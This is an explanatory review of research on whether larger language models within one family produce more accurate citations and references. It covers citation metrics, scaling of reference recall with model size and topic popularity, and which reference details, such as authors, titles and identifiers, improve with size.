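# Model size and citation accuracy: do larger language models in one family answer better without citing better?

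## What it means for answers to improve while citations do not

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. People use these models to look things up, and many ask for sources so they can check the answers. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and the larger versions cost more to run and generally answer more questions correctly. Researchers disagree about whether the sources also improve, partly because they measure different things when they evaluate citations.

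Size here means the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns during training. A model family is a group of models that one developer releases in several sizes and builds with similar methods. Google's PaLM, for instance, had versions with 8, 64 and 540 billion parameters. On a set of real Google search queries, they gave the expected answer to 14.6%, 27.6% and 39.6% of the questions, respectively, according to figures that *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) quotes from PaLM's developers.

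Comparing sizes within a family comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because models from different developers also differ in their data and training. Successive generations from one developer differ in those ways too, and the newer model does not always cite better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of fabricated references rose from 48.8% in one generation of Anthropic's small Haiku model to 56.8% in a later one.

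There are two good reasons to expect answers and citations to improve together. A larger model can store more of what it has read, including titles and authors. And when a model has documents in front of it, the passage that contains the answer is usually the one it should cite, so a model that reads better should also cite better. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) found some support for the second reason in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, which tested 18 models on questions with about twenty documents each. Most models cited the right documents more fully on the questions they answered correctly than on the whole set, by up to about 14 percentage points. This link is across questions rather than model sizes, so it does not establish that a larger model cites better. It may only mean that easy questions are easy both to answer and to source.

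The way developers train models gives some reason to doubt that enlarging a model will improve its citations. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Google's dialogue model LaMDA was pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Post-training then shapes how the model answers, cites, declines and uses tools. For LaMDA, paid workers looked up the model's claims with a search tool, rewrote its replies to fit what they found and added web addresses. The developers then trained the model to do the same. A developer can enlarge the pre-trained model without adding anything to its post-training.

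### What a good answer and a good citation are

Answer correctness is the share of attempted questions that a model gets right or, for long answers, the share of the expected points that it includes. Coverage is the share of all questions asked that it answers correctly. The two differ when a model declines to answer some questions. A model that declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the other 50 right has 80% correctness but 40% coverage.

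A citation can go wrong in more ways than an answer can, and it helps to ask three questions about it:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Are its details right?
3. Does it support the statement?

A fabricated reference matches no existing work. A reference to a real article may give the wrong year, but a patient reader may still find the article and see that it supports the claim. The most deceptive case is a real article, cited with correct details, that has nothing to do with the statement beside it. A reference is verifiable if it cites a real work and includes an identifier, such as a web address, that leads to it. Other details may still be wrong, and the work may still fail to support the claim.

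How hard these questions are depends on where the citation comes from. When a model cites from memory, it produces a reference from what it stored in training, with no search or supplied documents, and all three questions are open. For example, a model asked who first described the double helix of DNA and where they published it has to recall Watson and Crick, *Nature* and 1953. It may name the two men correctly but invent a title for their article. Early results in this setting were poor. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

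Citing supplied documents means pointing to passages that a person or search tool has placed in the model's prompt. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date and cites both documents has answered correctly with complete evidence. If it gives the date but replaces the first document with an irrelevant one, the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete, which Buchmann and Gurevych call a citation failure. If it answers "1960", the error is in the answer, because no choice of documents could support it. Since the documents exist and the model only has to copy their numbers, checking its citations mainly means checking whether the documents support the statement.

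To score that support, most researchers use two measures. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support. Take an answer of three sentences. The first carries three citations, two of which support it, and the others carry none. Precision is two out of three and recall is one out of three. A system that attached every page on the internet to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. To reward both at once, Liu and his co-authors combine the two in citation F1, their harmonic mean:

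F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the three-sentence answer, this comes to 44%, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be. When researchers know in advance which documents contain the evidence, as in the Kinshasa example, recall usually means the share of those documents that the model cites.

None of these measures captures answer quality. To show this, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Citation precision and recall were both 98.7%, because a text supports its own sentences, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the expected points, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

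The same experiments produced the opposite case, in which good answers had poor citations. On a set of "how" and "why" questions, ChatGPT included 18.6% of the expected points when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it worked from retrieved passages. But when a search program then tried to match a passage to each sentence written from memory, citation recall was about 15%, against 51% for the answers written from passages. Many of the remembered statements were correct but resembled nothing the search had found. If a larger model owes its extra correct answers mainly to a larger memory, its citations could improve less than its answers for the same reason.

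### An example with one hundred questions

Two people can look at the same results and disagree about whether citations improved. In an invented example, two models from one family answer the same 100 questions. The small model answers 40 correctly and supports 20 of those answers with a real, correctly described source that backs the answer. The larger model answers 80 correctly and supports 40 of them this way.

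| Out of 100 questions | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 80 |
| Correct, with a good source | 20 | 40 |
| Correct, without a good source | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 20 |
| Share of correct answers with a good source | 50% | 50% |

Both models give a good source for 50% of their correct answers, so citations did not improve by that measure. But coverage, the share of questions answered correctly, rose from 40% to 80%, so the share of all questions that got a correct, well-sourced answer doubled from 20% to 40%. The two results differ because the first divides by correct answers and the second by all the questions asked. Whenever coverage rises and the rate per correct answer holds steady, the number of well-sourced answers rises in proportion.

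Correct answers without a good source also double, from 20 to 40, so users of the larger model get more true statements that the cited source does not help them check. They also get far fewer wrong answers, so it would be odd to call the larger model worse.

The complaint would be more serious if the larger model supported only 30 of its 80 correct answers. The rate per correct answer would then fall to 37.5%, while the number of well-sourced answers would still rise by half, from 20 to 30. Citing would fail to improve on either measure only if the larger model supported 20 or fewer. A finding that "citations did not improve" could describe any of these cases, so a reader needs to know what the researchers divided by.

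### Where the claim comes from

The claim came from evaluations that scored answers and citations separately. The work on LaMDA, which had versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, was a precursor. In their summary, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that enlarging the model improved conversation quality but did less for factual grounding, the share of its factual replies that authoritative sources support. Their detailed results, however, show that grounding also rose with model size. Their "citation accuracy" figure measured whether replies that needed a web address had one, not whether the page supported the reply.

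Later in 2022, Bohnet and colleagues asked systems for a short answer with a supporting paragraph and scored the two separately. The systems that did best on one score were often not the best on the other, and the correlation between the scores was a modest 0.45. The system with the best-supported answers wrote them with a model of only 3 billion parameters. Human judges found 65.5% of its answers supported, and 41.1% matched the expected answer. A 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained to name a web page along with its answer, matched the expected answer 50.1% of the time, but only 46.0% of its answers were supported. These systems differed in design as well as size, so the contrast cannot be attributed to size. Some of the mismatch also arose because the answer key was out of date in places and correct answers in unexpected wording were marked down.

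Liu, Zhang and Liang found an even sharper divide between useful answers and precise citations in four commercial search engines that write answers. Engines whose answers people rated as more useful had less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. That correlation is based on only four products, and an answer that seems useful may still be wrong. The researchers suspected that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

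Cao and Wang (2024) appear to have made the earliest clear statement about sizes within one family, in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*. They gave models a question and a set of documents, some relevant and some not, and asked for a paragraph with citations placed inside the sentences. They scored answer correctness by how many facts from a Wikipedia paragraph the answer included, and citation quality by how well each cited document supported the fact beside it. In the introduction, they report that "larger model sizes increase answer quality but not citation quality". In the results section, they claim only that larger size does not guarantee better citations.

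The milder version fits their numbers better. The study included only one pair of models from a single family with published sizes, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the models read summaries of the documents, the larger one had a higher answer score (21.9 versus 19.8) but a lower citation score (21.2 versus 30.1). The pattern was the same with shortened documents. In the study's other comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both scores were higher for GPT-4 when the models read summaries. The answer score rose slightly, from 22.1 to 24.5, and the citation score rose from 29.8 to 47.0. But these two models are weak evidence about size, because OpenAI has not published their sizes and they belong to different generations.

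Gao and colleagues had tested the same two sizes of Llama 2, along with a third of 70 billion parameters. On questions with several valid short answers, correctness rose with size, from 33.9% to 35.2% to 41.5%, while citation recall fell from 50.9% to 38.4% and then climbed to 62.9%. Citation recall also dipped at the middle size and recovered at the largest on their other two sets of questions. The drop that Cao and Wang observed looks real, since it also appeared in this separate test. But whether citing seems to get worse or better with size depends on which models are compared, since the largest model cited better than the smallest.

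Other studies have found that larger models do cite better. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) introduced a special training method, after which models in the Qwen and Llama families cited from memory more accurately with each step up in size. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models cited supplied documents more precisely, though it compared models from different families.

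## How recall of references from memory changes with model size

When models cite from memory, the larger model does better in nearly every test that compares sizes within one family. As models grow, recall improves first for well-known subjects and famous papers, and much later for obscure ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Predictable Confabulations*, in which Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models. They fitted a formula that predicts the quality of a model's references from its size and from how much people have written on the topic.

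### How the test worked

Smith and colleagues asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups, each running from broad to narrow. One group starts with education, on which the OpenAlex catalogue lists 5.9 million scholarly works, and ends with school dropout prevention in rural areas, on which it lists 32. The models returned 8,913 references in all. (The count of 38 includes three Qwen models twice, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off.)

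SourceVerify, a checking service, searched for each reference in several catalogues and compared up to five details with the record it found. The title and the identifier each carry 25% of the weight, the authors 20%, and the year and the venue 15% each. A matching detail earns 1 point, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, an unconfirmed detail 0, and a contradicted detail −1. Details missing from the reference do not count. The authenticity score is the weighted average of these points, or zero if that average is negative.

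Suppose a model gives the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier. The reference's authenticity score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. Another language model, Kimi K2, then judged whether the work was relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). Quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance, so a partly relevant paper in this example would score 0.30. The score covers whether a source exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports a particular statement, because the models listed references without making claims.

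Four people checked 288 of the references by hand, and SourceVerify's results matched 94.4% of their ratings. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it had failed to confirm, and it never passed a fabricated reference as real, so the scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high. The check was important because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, and the agreement figures leave out Smith's own ratings. The relevance judge's ratings nearly always matched people's on whether a work was relevant, but often differed on whether it was fully or partly relevant. Changing how much credit partly relevant works received hardly affected the ranking of the models.

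### The formula

To fit the formula, Smith and colleagues used 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All 16 are dense models, which use every parameter for each fragment of text. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them at a time, so it has a total size and a smaller active size.) The result was:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

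P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works that OpenAlex lists on the topic. The study does not state the unit of P, but only billions give sensible results. If P counted single parameters, even the smallest model would score almost 1 on every topic. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when x is 0 and flattens at both ends.

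For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, the sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and the predicted quality is 0.26. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes and for the topic with 32 works.

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
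| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, recall improves three times as much on the popular topic as on the rare one. Beyond 405 billion, it improves twice as much on the rare topic as on the popular one, which has little room left to improve. Smith and colleagues call this "coverage expansion, not uniform improvement", meaning that a larger model mostly adds topics and papers that a smaller one could not recall, and improves less and less on familiar material.

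The last row lies outside the range of the fitted models, but we can check it against a real model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1,600 billion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, almost as predicted, and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, well below the prediction. However, comparing only these two topics overstates how closely the model's scores follow the number of works. Across all 24 topics, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

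Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, but the rounded coefficients in the formula give about 33 trillion. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates far beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 0.4 trillion parameters. Changing only the first coefficient by up to its standard error of 0.09 gives anywhere from about 18 to 66 trillion. The estimate is best read as meaning that the model would have to be far larger than any tested.

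Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality across the 384 pairs of model and topic, and size and topic together explain 60%. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 each have a version with 8 billion parameters, but the Llama 3.1 version scored 0.32 on average, while the Qwen3 version scored 0.05 with reasoning off.

### Why size and familiarity would work together

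Smith and colleagues explain the formula by treating each stored fact as a signal that the model has to pick out from interference by all the others. The argument has five steps:

1. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. Training presents it with more facts than there are dimensions, so the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.
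2. When the model recalls one fact, the facts that overlap with it interfere. If the directions are close to random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of usable dimensions. It is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. A model with more parameters has more dimensions and therefore less interference.
3. A fact that appears more often in the training text has a stronger signal. The model recalls it if the signal is stronger than the interference.
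4. A few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Smith and colleagues assume that frequency falls as a fixed power of a fact's rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Each reduction in interference then brings a further batch of rarer facts within reach.
5. The share of facts recalled is therefore proportional to a power of P multiplied by a power of S. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum in the formula, and the logistic function keeps the score between 0 and 1.

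Earlier research supports the first step, having found strong overlap of this kind in four families of open models. The later steps assume that usable dimensions grow as a power of the parameter count, signal strength as a power of frequency, and frequency as a power of the number of works on a topic. The experiment cannot test these assumptions separately because the coefficients reflect only their combined effect. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function for convenience and did not derive it.

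The number of works is also an ambiguous measure. A topic with more papers has more citations to its classics, which should make the classics easier to recall, but it also has more papers to remember. The models also chose which ten references to give, and a model that lists the papers it remembers best will score higher than it would on a random sample of the literature. The formula could therefore fit the data even if the explanation behind it were wrong.

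Other research supports the role of frequency. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could identify who wrote academic papers. All three made fewer errors on papers with more citations, which training text presumably mentions more often.

A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished these failures from facts the model never stored. As models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up more of the errors. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Step-by-step reasoning cut that to 11–12%. This fits the idea of interference, in which a signal can be present but too weak to pick out.

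Reasoning was less useful for references in the tests by Smith and colleagues. Turning it on raised the quality score of the smallest Qwen3 model from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered the score of the 14-billion-parameter model from 0.23 to 0.17 and that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.29 to 0.21. These models are small, so they may never have stored many of the references.

### What changes within a family

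Average quality rose with every step up in size in all four families:

| Family | Average quality at each size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.08 (1 billion), 0.32 (8 billion), 0.61 (70 billion), 0.64 (405 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.08 (4 billion), 0.11 (12 billion), 0.22 (27 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 0.05 (8 billion), 0.23 (14 billion), 0.29 (32 billion) |
| Mistral | 0.31 (24 billion), 0.36 (123 billion), 0.56 (250 billion) |

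Smith and colleagues fitted a separate line to each family and found that the logarithm of model size explained 74% to 94% of the variation in average quality. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 0.22 to 0.24 in Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The gain was much larger in Qwen, at 0.37, mainly because the smallest model scored close to zero. The Gemma fit includes one model from the next generation, Gemma 4, so some of that slope may come from newer training. All the fits use very few models, with six for Llama, four for Gemma and three each for Mistral and Qwen, and a line fits almost any steady rise well when there are only three points.

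The Llama results also show the gains slowing. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the model with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The share it could not verify fell from 42% to 18% to 13%. The rest were often real papers with some details wrong. The slowdown may be partly due to training, because the largest model in this comparison was a base version without post-training. Hermes, a further-trained version of the same model, scored 0.70 on quality, compared with 0.64 for the base version.

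The smallest models fill in a template more than they recall references. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. The smallest Qwen3 model listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Larger models also recall papers that are less famous. Smith and colleagues looked up citation counts for the real papers that each model named. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 806 (base) and 589 (Hermes) for the versions with 405 billion. Across ten models from four families, the median fell by a little more than half with each tenfold increase in size. The true decline may be steeper, because the researchers could not find counts for about a tenth of the papers, and those were mostly obscure. For someone compiling a reading list, this may be the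 most useful effect of size, since a paper with thousands of citations is easy to find without a model.

### Other comparisons of size

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit by M. Z. Naser, is another large test that compares model sizes. Naser asked ten models for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, using two wordings and repeating each request three times. A program looked for each of the 69,557 resulting citations in three scholarly databases and scored the closest match out of 100. The title determined 60% of the score, and the authors and year 20% each. In the main results, citations scoring below 80 count as fabricated.

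That threshold is strict. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Many of the "fabricated" references were therefore real works with garbled details. The table gives the fabrication rate at this threshold and at a looser one of 65.

| What changes | Models | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 4 Scout to Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
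| Size | GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Generation | GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
| Generation | Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |

The larger model had a lower fabrication rate in both pairs and at both thresholds. But Naser also had the models choose five papers at a time from supplied lists, and the rates appear to include those choices as well as citations from memory. The overall fabrication rate was about 42%, lower than the 55% and 74% for the two kinds of request from memory. Based on the number of prompts, each model would have given about 3,000 citations from the lists. The two GPT-5 models gave only 3,293 and 3,555 citations in total, so their comparison may reflect copying from a list more than recall. The Llama models gave more than 8,000 each, so their comparison is the better test of memory.

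Two other studies found that the Llama model Maverick recalled references better than Scout, another Llama model. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick 400 billion, but both use 17 billion at a time. Smith and colleagues measured average quality of 0.21 for Scout and 0.61 for Maverick. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Scout gave a verifiable reference in 2.2% of its responses and Maverick in 36.5%. Since both models use the same number of parameters at a time, the total seems to matter more for this kind of recall, though the two models may also differ in training.

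Topaz and colleagues also found that larger models gave a higher share of verifiable references in the other families they tested. The share rose from 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.9% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to 12.9% for the one with 235 billion. They caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training.

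Tests of other rare facts support both findings. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked many models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Some of the hardest asked for a computer scientist's field and a piece of evidence, such as the title of one of their papers. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number of active parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer the question about researchers whose work had 10 to 50 citations.

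### Newer models are not always better

The two generational comparisons in Naser's audit went in opposite directions. Naser offers three possible reasons for the rise in fabrication from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5: training that made the model more cautious in general but not about citations, training data with fewer academic records, and a lack of tests that would have revealed the problem. The audit's results don't show which is right. The real papers that Haiku 4.5 named also had a lower median citation count, 362 compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. Naming less-cited papers is therefore not a sign of better memory unless the references are also accurate.

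In the results from Smith and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 scored lower than the same-sized version of the older Llama 3.1, 0.45 against 0.61. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so the test shows only that progress from one generation to the next is not steady.

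Li's results suggest why newer models of a given size can answer questions better without recalling more references. Better training lets a small model reason and follow instructions as well as a much larger one from a few years earlier. But a model cannot deduce a founding date or the title of an obscure paper, so it has to store such facts. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement in the recall of rare facts over time after controlling for model size. A new small model may therefore match an old large one on exam questions but recall fewer references.

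### Models from late 2026

In at least one field, Thai law, the best recent models almost never invent a source. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on deciding real court cases from memory and citing the applicable sections of law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Small open models were far less reliable. Nemotron 3 Nano, with about 32 billion parameters, invented 44.3% of the sections it cited.

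Even when a section cited by a model existed, it was often not one the court had relied on. Nearly all the commercial models had a citation F1 between 0.26 and 0.60 when working from memory, although some of the shortfall may come from related sections that they cited in addition to the court's. Statutes are also easier to cite from memory than scholarly papers. A country has a limited number of laws, and their sections are numbered in order, so even a guess may match a section that exists.

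The same test includes a few comparisons within families. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers from memory scored 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 4.8 for Sonnet 5.5 and 6.3 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, but their prices rise in the same order. NVIDIA publishes the sizes of its Nemotron 3 models. From Nano to the larger Super, which has 124 billion parameters, the answer score rose from 1.2 to 2.1. Citation F1, taking the best of three attempts, rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

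Stanford University researchers found that the newest models hardly ever cite works that do not exist, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Earlier in the year, Topaz and colleagues had found much higher rates. In their test, the five models first released between January and May 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. Their task was harder than listing well-known works because the models had to supply the reference missing from a specific passage, and in 50 of the 69 passages the original reference was itself a fabrication.

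## Which details of a reference improve with size

The main details of a reference are usually its title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference that published the work) and identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that leads to the work online). A model that cites from memory has to recall each one, and it often gets some right and others wrong. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 89% of the references that failed the check still scored at least 50 out of 100 when compared with a real work.

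Recall improves with model size and topic familiarity, but the gains vary by detail. Larger models name real papers and give working identifiers much more often than smaller ones. Author lists improve less reliably and are often wrong even when the rest of the reference is right.

### Real papers with the wrong authors

In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, 26 models from eight developers had to supply the missing references without searching the web. The 69 passages came from ten fields, including cardiology and public health. The oldest model dated from March 2023 and the newest from May 2026. The researchers looked up each title in four catalogues and sorted the 24,518 responses into four categories:

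- **Verifiable (30.9%):** the title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it.
- **Partial match (12.0%):** the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- **Fabricated (55.4%):** the title matches no paper in the catalogues.
- **Declined (1.7%):** the model refused to give a reference.

Some partial matches had the identifier of a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

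The journal was right in 97.1% of the verifiable references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Every detail was right in 48.3% of the verifiable references, or 14.9% of all responses.

These figures overstate how easy journals and years are to get right. A reference counts as verifiable only if the model got the title and an identifier right, so the model can probably reproduce that paper's other details too. Among partial matches, the journal was right in 67.7% and the year in 65.0%.

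The table below shows how each detail changes with size across individual models. Each identifier figure is the number of verifiable references divided by the number of references that named a real paper. The GPT-4o and Claude models are ordered by how their developers market them, because their sizes are unpublished.

| Models, from smaller to larger | Named a real paper | Verifiable | Identifier right, if the paper was real | Authors right, if verifiable |
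|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 23.2%, 49.4% | 13.1%, 34.6% | 56%, 70% | 43.0%, 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 16.9%, 51.7% | 2.2%, 36.5% | 13%, 71% | 43.8%, 60.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, 32B, 235B | 8.4%, 10.5%, 23.9% | 0.9%, 2.1%, 12.9% | 11%, 20%, 54% | not reported, 20.0%, 24.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 16.6%, 64.1% | 8.3%, 47.1% | 50%, 73% | 46.8%, 29.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5%, 84.4% | 34.3%, 76.6% | 65%, 91% | 61.8%, 28.7% |

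In all five families, the larger models named real papers more often and gave a working identifier for more of those papers. Author lists improved in the Gemini and Llama families and slightly in Qwen3, although the figures for Scout and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are based on only about 15 references each. In the GPT-4o and Claude pairs, the larger model's author lists were much worse.

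The larger models weren't necessarily worse at recalling authors. Sonnet 4.5 gave more than twice as many verifiable references per response as Haiku 4.5, and the additional papers may have had authors who are harder to recall. If we divide by all responses instead, about 22% of Sonnet's had a verifiable reference with the right authors, compared with 21% of Haiku's. The share was about 14% for GPT-4o and about 4% for GPT-4o mini.

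Testing every model on the same papers avoids this problem. *Dreaming Up Authors* had three models name who wrote the same 9,108 papers, and Sonnet 4.5 did best. On papers with more than 4,096 citations, its error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, was 17%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The test did not include Haiku, so it doesn't show which of the two Claude models can name more authors correctly.

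The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to come from a difference in the papers they named. They gave almost the same share of verifiable references, 76.6% for Sonnet and 77.6% for Opus, but Opus had the right authors in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of Opus's responses were right in every detail, compared with 19.9% of Sonnet's. Opus is the larger tier, but Opus 4.6 also came out five months after Sonnet 4.5, so newer training could be the cause. Haiku 4.5 is from a smaller tier than Sonnet and came out only a month after it, yet it had a much higher author score, so size alone can't explain the scores of these three models.

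Some of the differences could also come from how many names a model tends to write. Topaz and colleagues required every listed name to match the real authors in order, but let a model stop early with "et al." A model that names the first author and stops gets full credit, while one that continues and invents a single coauthor gets none.

### The order of difficulty in computer science

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, compared the details across all references, including fabricated ones. They asked nine models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 or 15 and in eight citation styles. The models produced about 108,000 references, or 12,000 each. A program checked each detail against the OpenAlex catalogue, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts checked a sample of 200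 results and agreed with 93% of them.

Authors were the hardest detail for every model to get right. Venues were usually the next hardest, and titles and years were about equally easy. The exception was a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which got venues right slightly more often than titles in the longer lists. The difficulty of identifiers relative to the other details varied between models. Citation style made no measurable difference, but the first two references in a list were the most reliable.

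The table gives the results for lists of 15 references from two dense Qwen2.5 models and a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.

| Detail correct | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.1% | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Venue | 23.0% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Title | 29.1% | 40.2% | 34.4% |
| Year | 27.4% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Identifier | 20.0% | 53.5% | 20.2% |

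Every detail improved from the smaller Qwen2.5 model to the larger one. Accuracy rose by 34 percentage points for identifiers, 11 for titles and only 6 for authors. In relative terms, author accuracy almost doubled while title accuracy rose by about 38%, but author accuracy started so low that the larger model still got 87% of the author lists wrong. In lists of 15 references, none of the nine models got more than 14% of the author lists right.

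The mixture-of-experts model did at least as well as the 14-billion-parameter model on every detail, although it uses far fewer parameters at a time. This fits the evidence that total size matters more for recall than active size. But Qwen3 is also newer than Qwen2.5, so better training may explain some of the result.

The larger Qwen2.5 model's identifier score is an outlier, as no other model got more than 30% of identifiers right in lists of 15. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model had memorised unusually many exact identifiers. But it would be odd for a model to know a paper's identifier more often than its title, and the checking method may be partly responsible. The program looked up the identifier first, so if a model attached one real paper's identifier to another's title, the program may have counted the identifier as right and the title as wrong.

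Size does not guarantee a high identifier score. A version of the same 32-billion-parameter model, further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, got only 18.8% of identifiers right. Its author accuracy was almost unchanged at 13.3%.

### Tracing the errors to neurons

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the larger Qwen2.5 model's internal activity whether a particular detail of a reference was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the detail it was trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, so a probe that could spot invented authors was almost useless for spotting wrong years.

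We would expect this result if models recalled each detail separately. But each probe used only the activity for its own part of the reference, so a probe trained on names may have failed on years because a model represents names and numbers differently. Probes also transferred better between details in a Mistral model, so the separation is not equally strong in every model.

Next, the researchers identified the neurons whose activity best predicted errors in each detail, between 30 and 224 out of 1.77 million. Switching off the neurons for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off those for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Doing the same for identifiers barely improved identifier accuracy, and for years and venues it lowered accuracy. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on all five details.

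These gains are small given the size of the test. Each condition covered about 100 references, so an improvement of six percentage points is about six references. The advantage over switching off random neurons was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

Amplifying the selected neurons had a larger effect. At four times their normal activity, accuracy fell on every detail the neurons were linked to, and title accuracy dropped to 4.7%. However, amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, and the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the damage may have been general. The experiments suggest that a model can fail on different details for different reasons, but they used only one model, so they cannot show how this changes with size.

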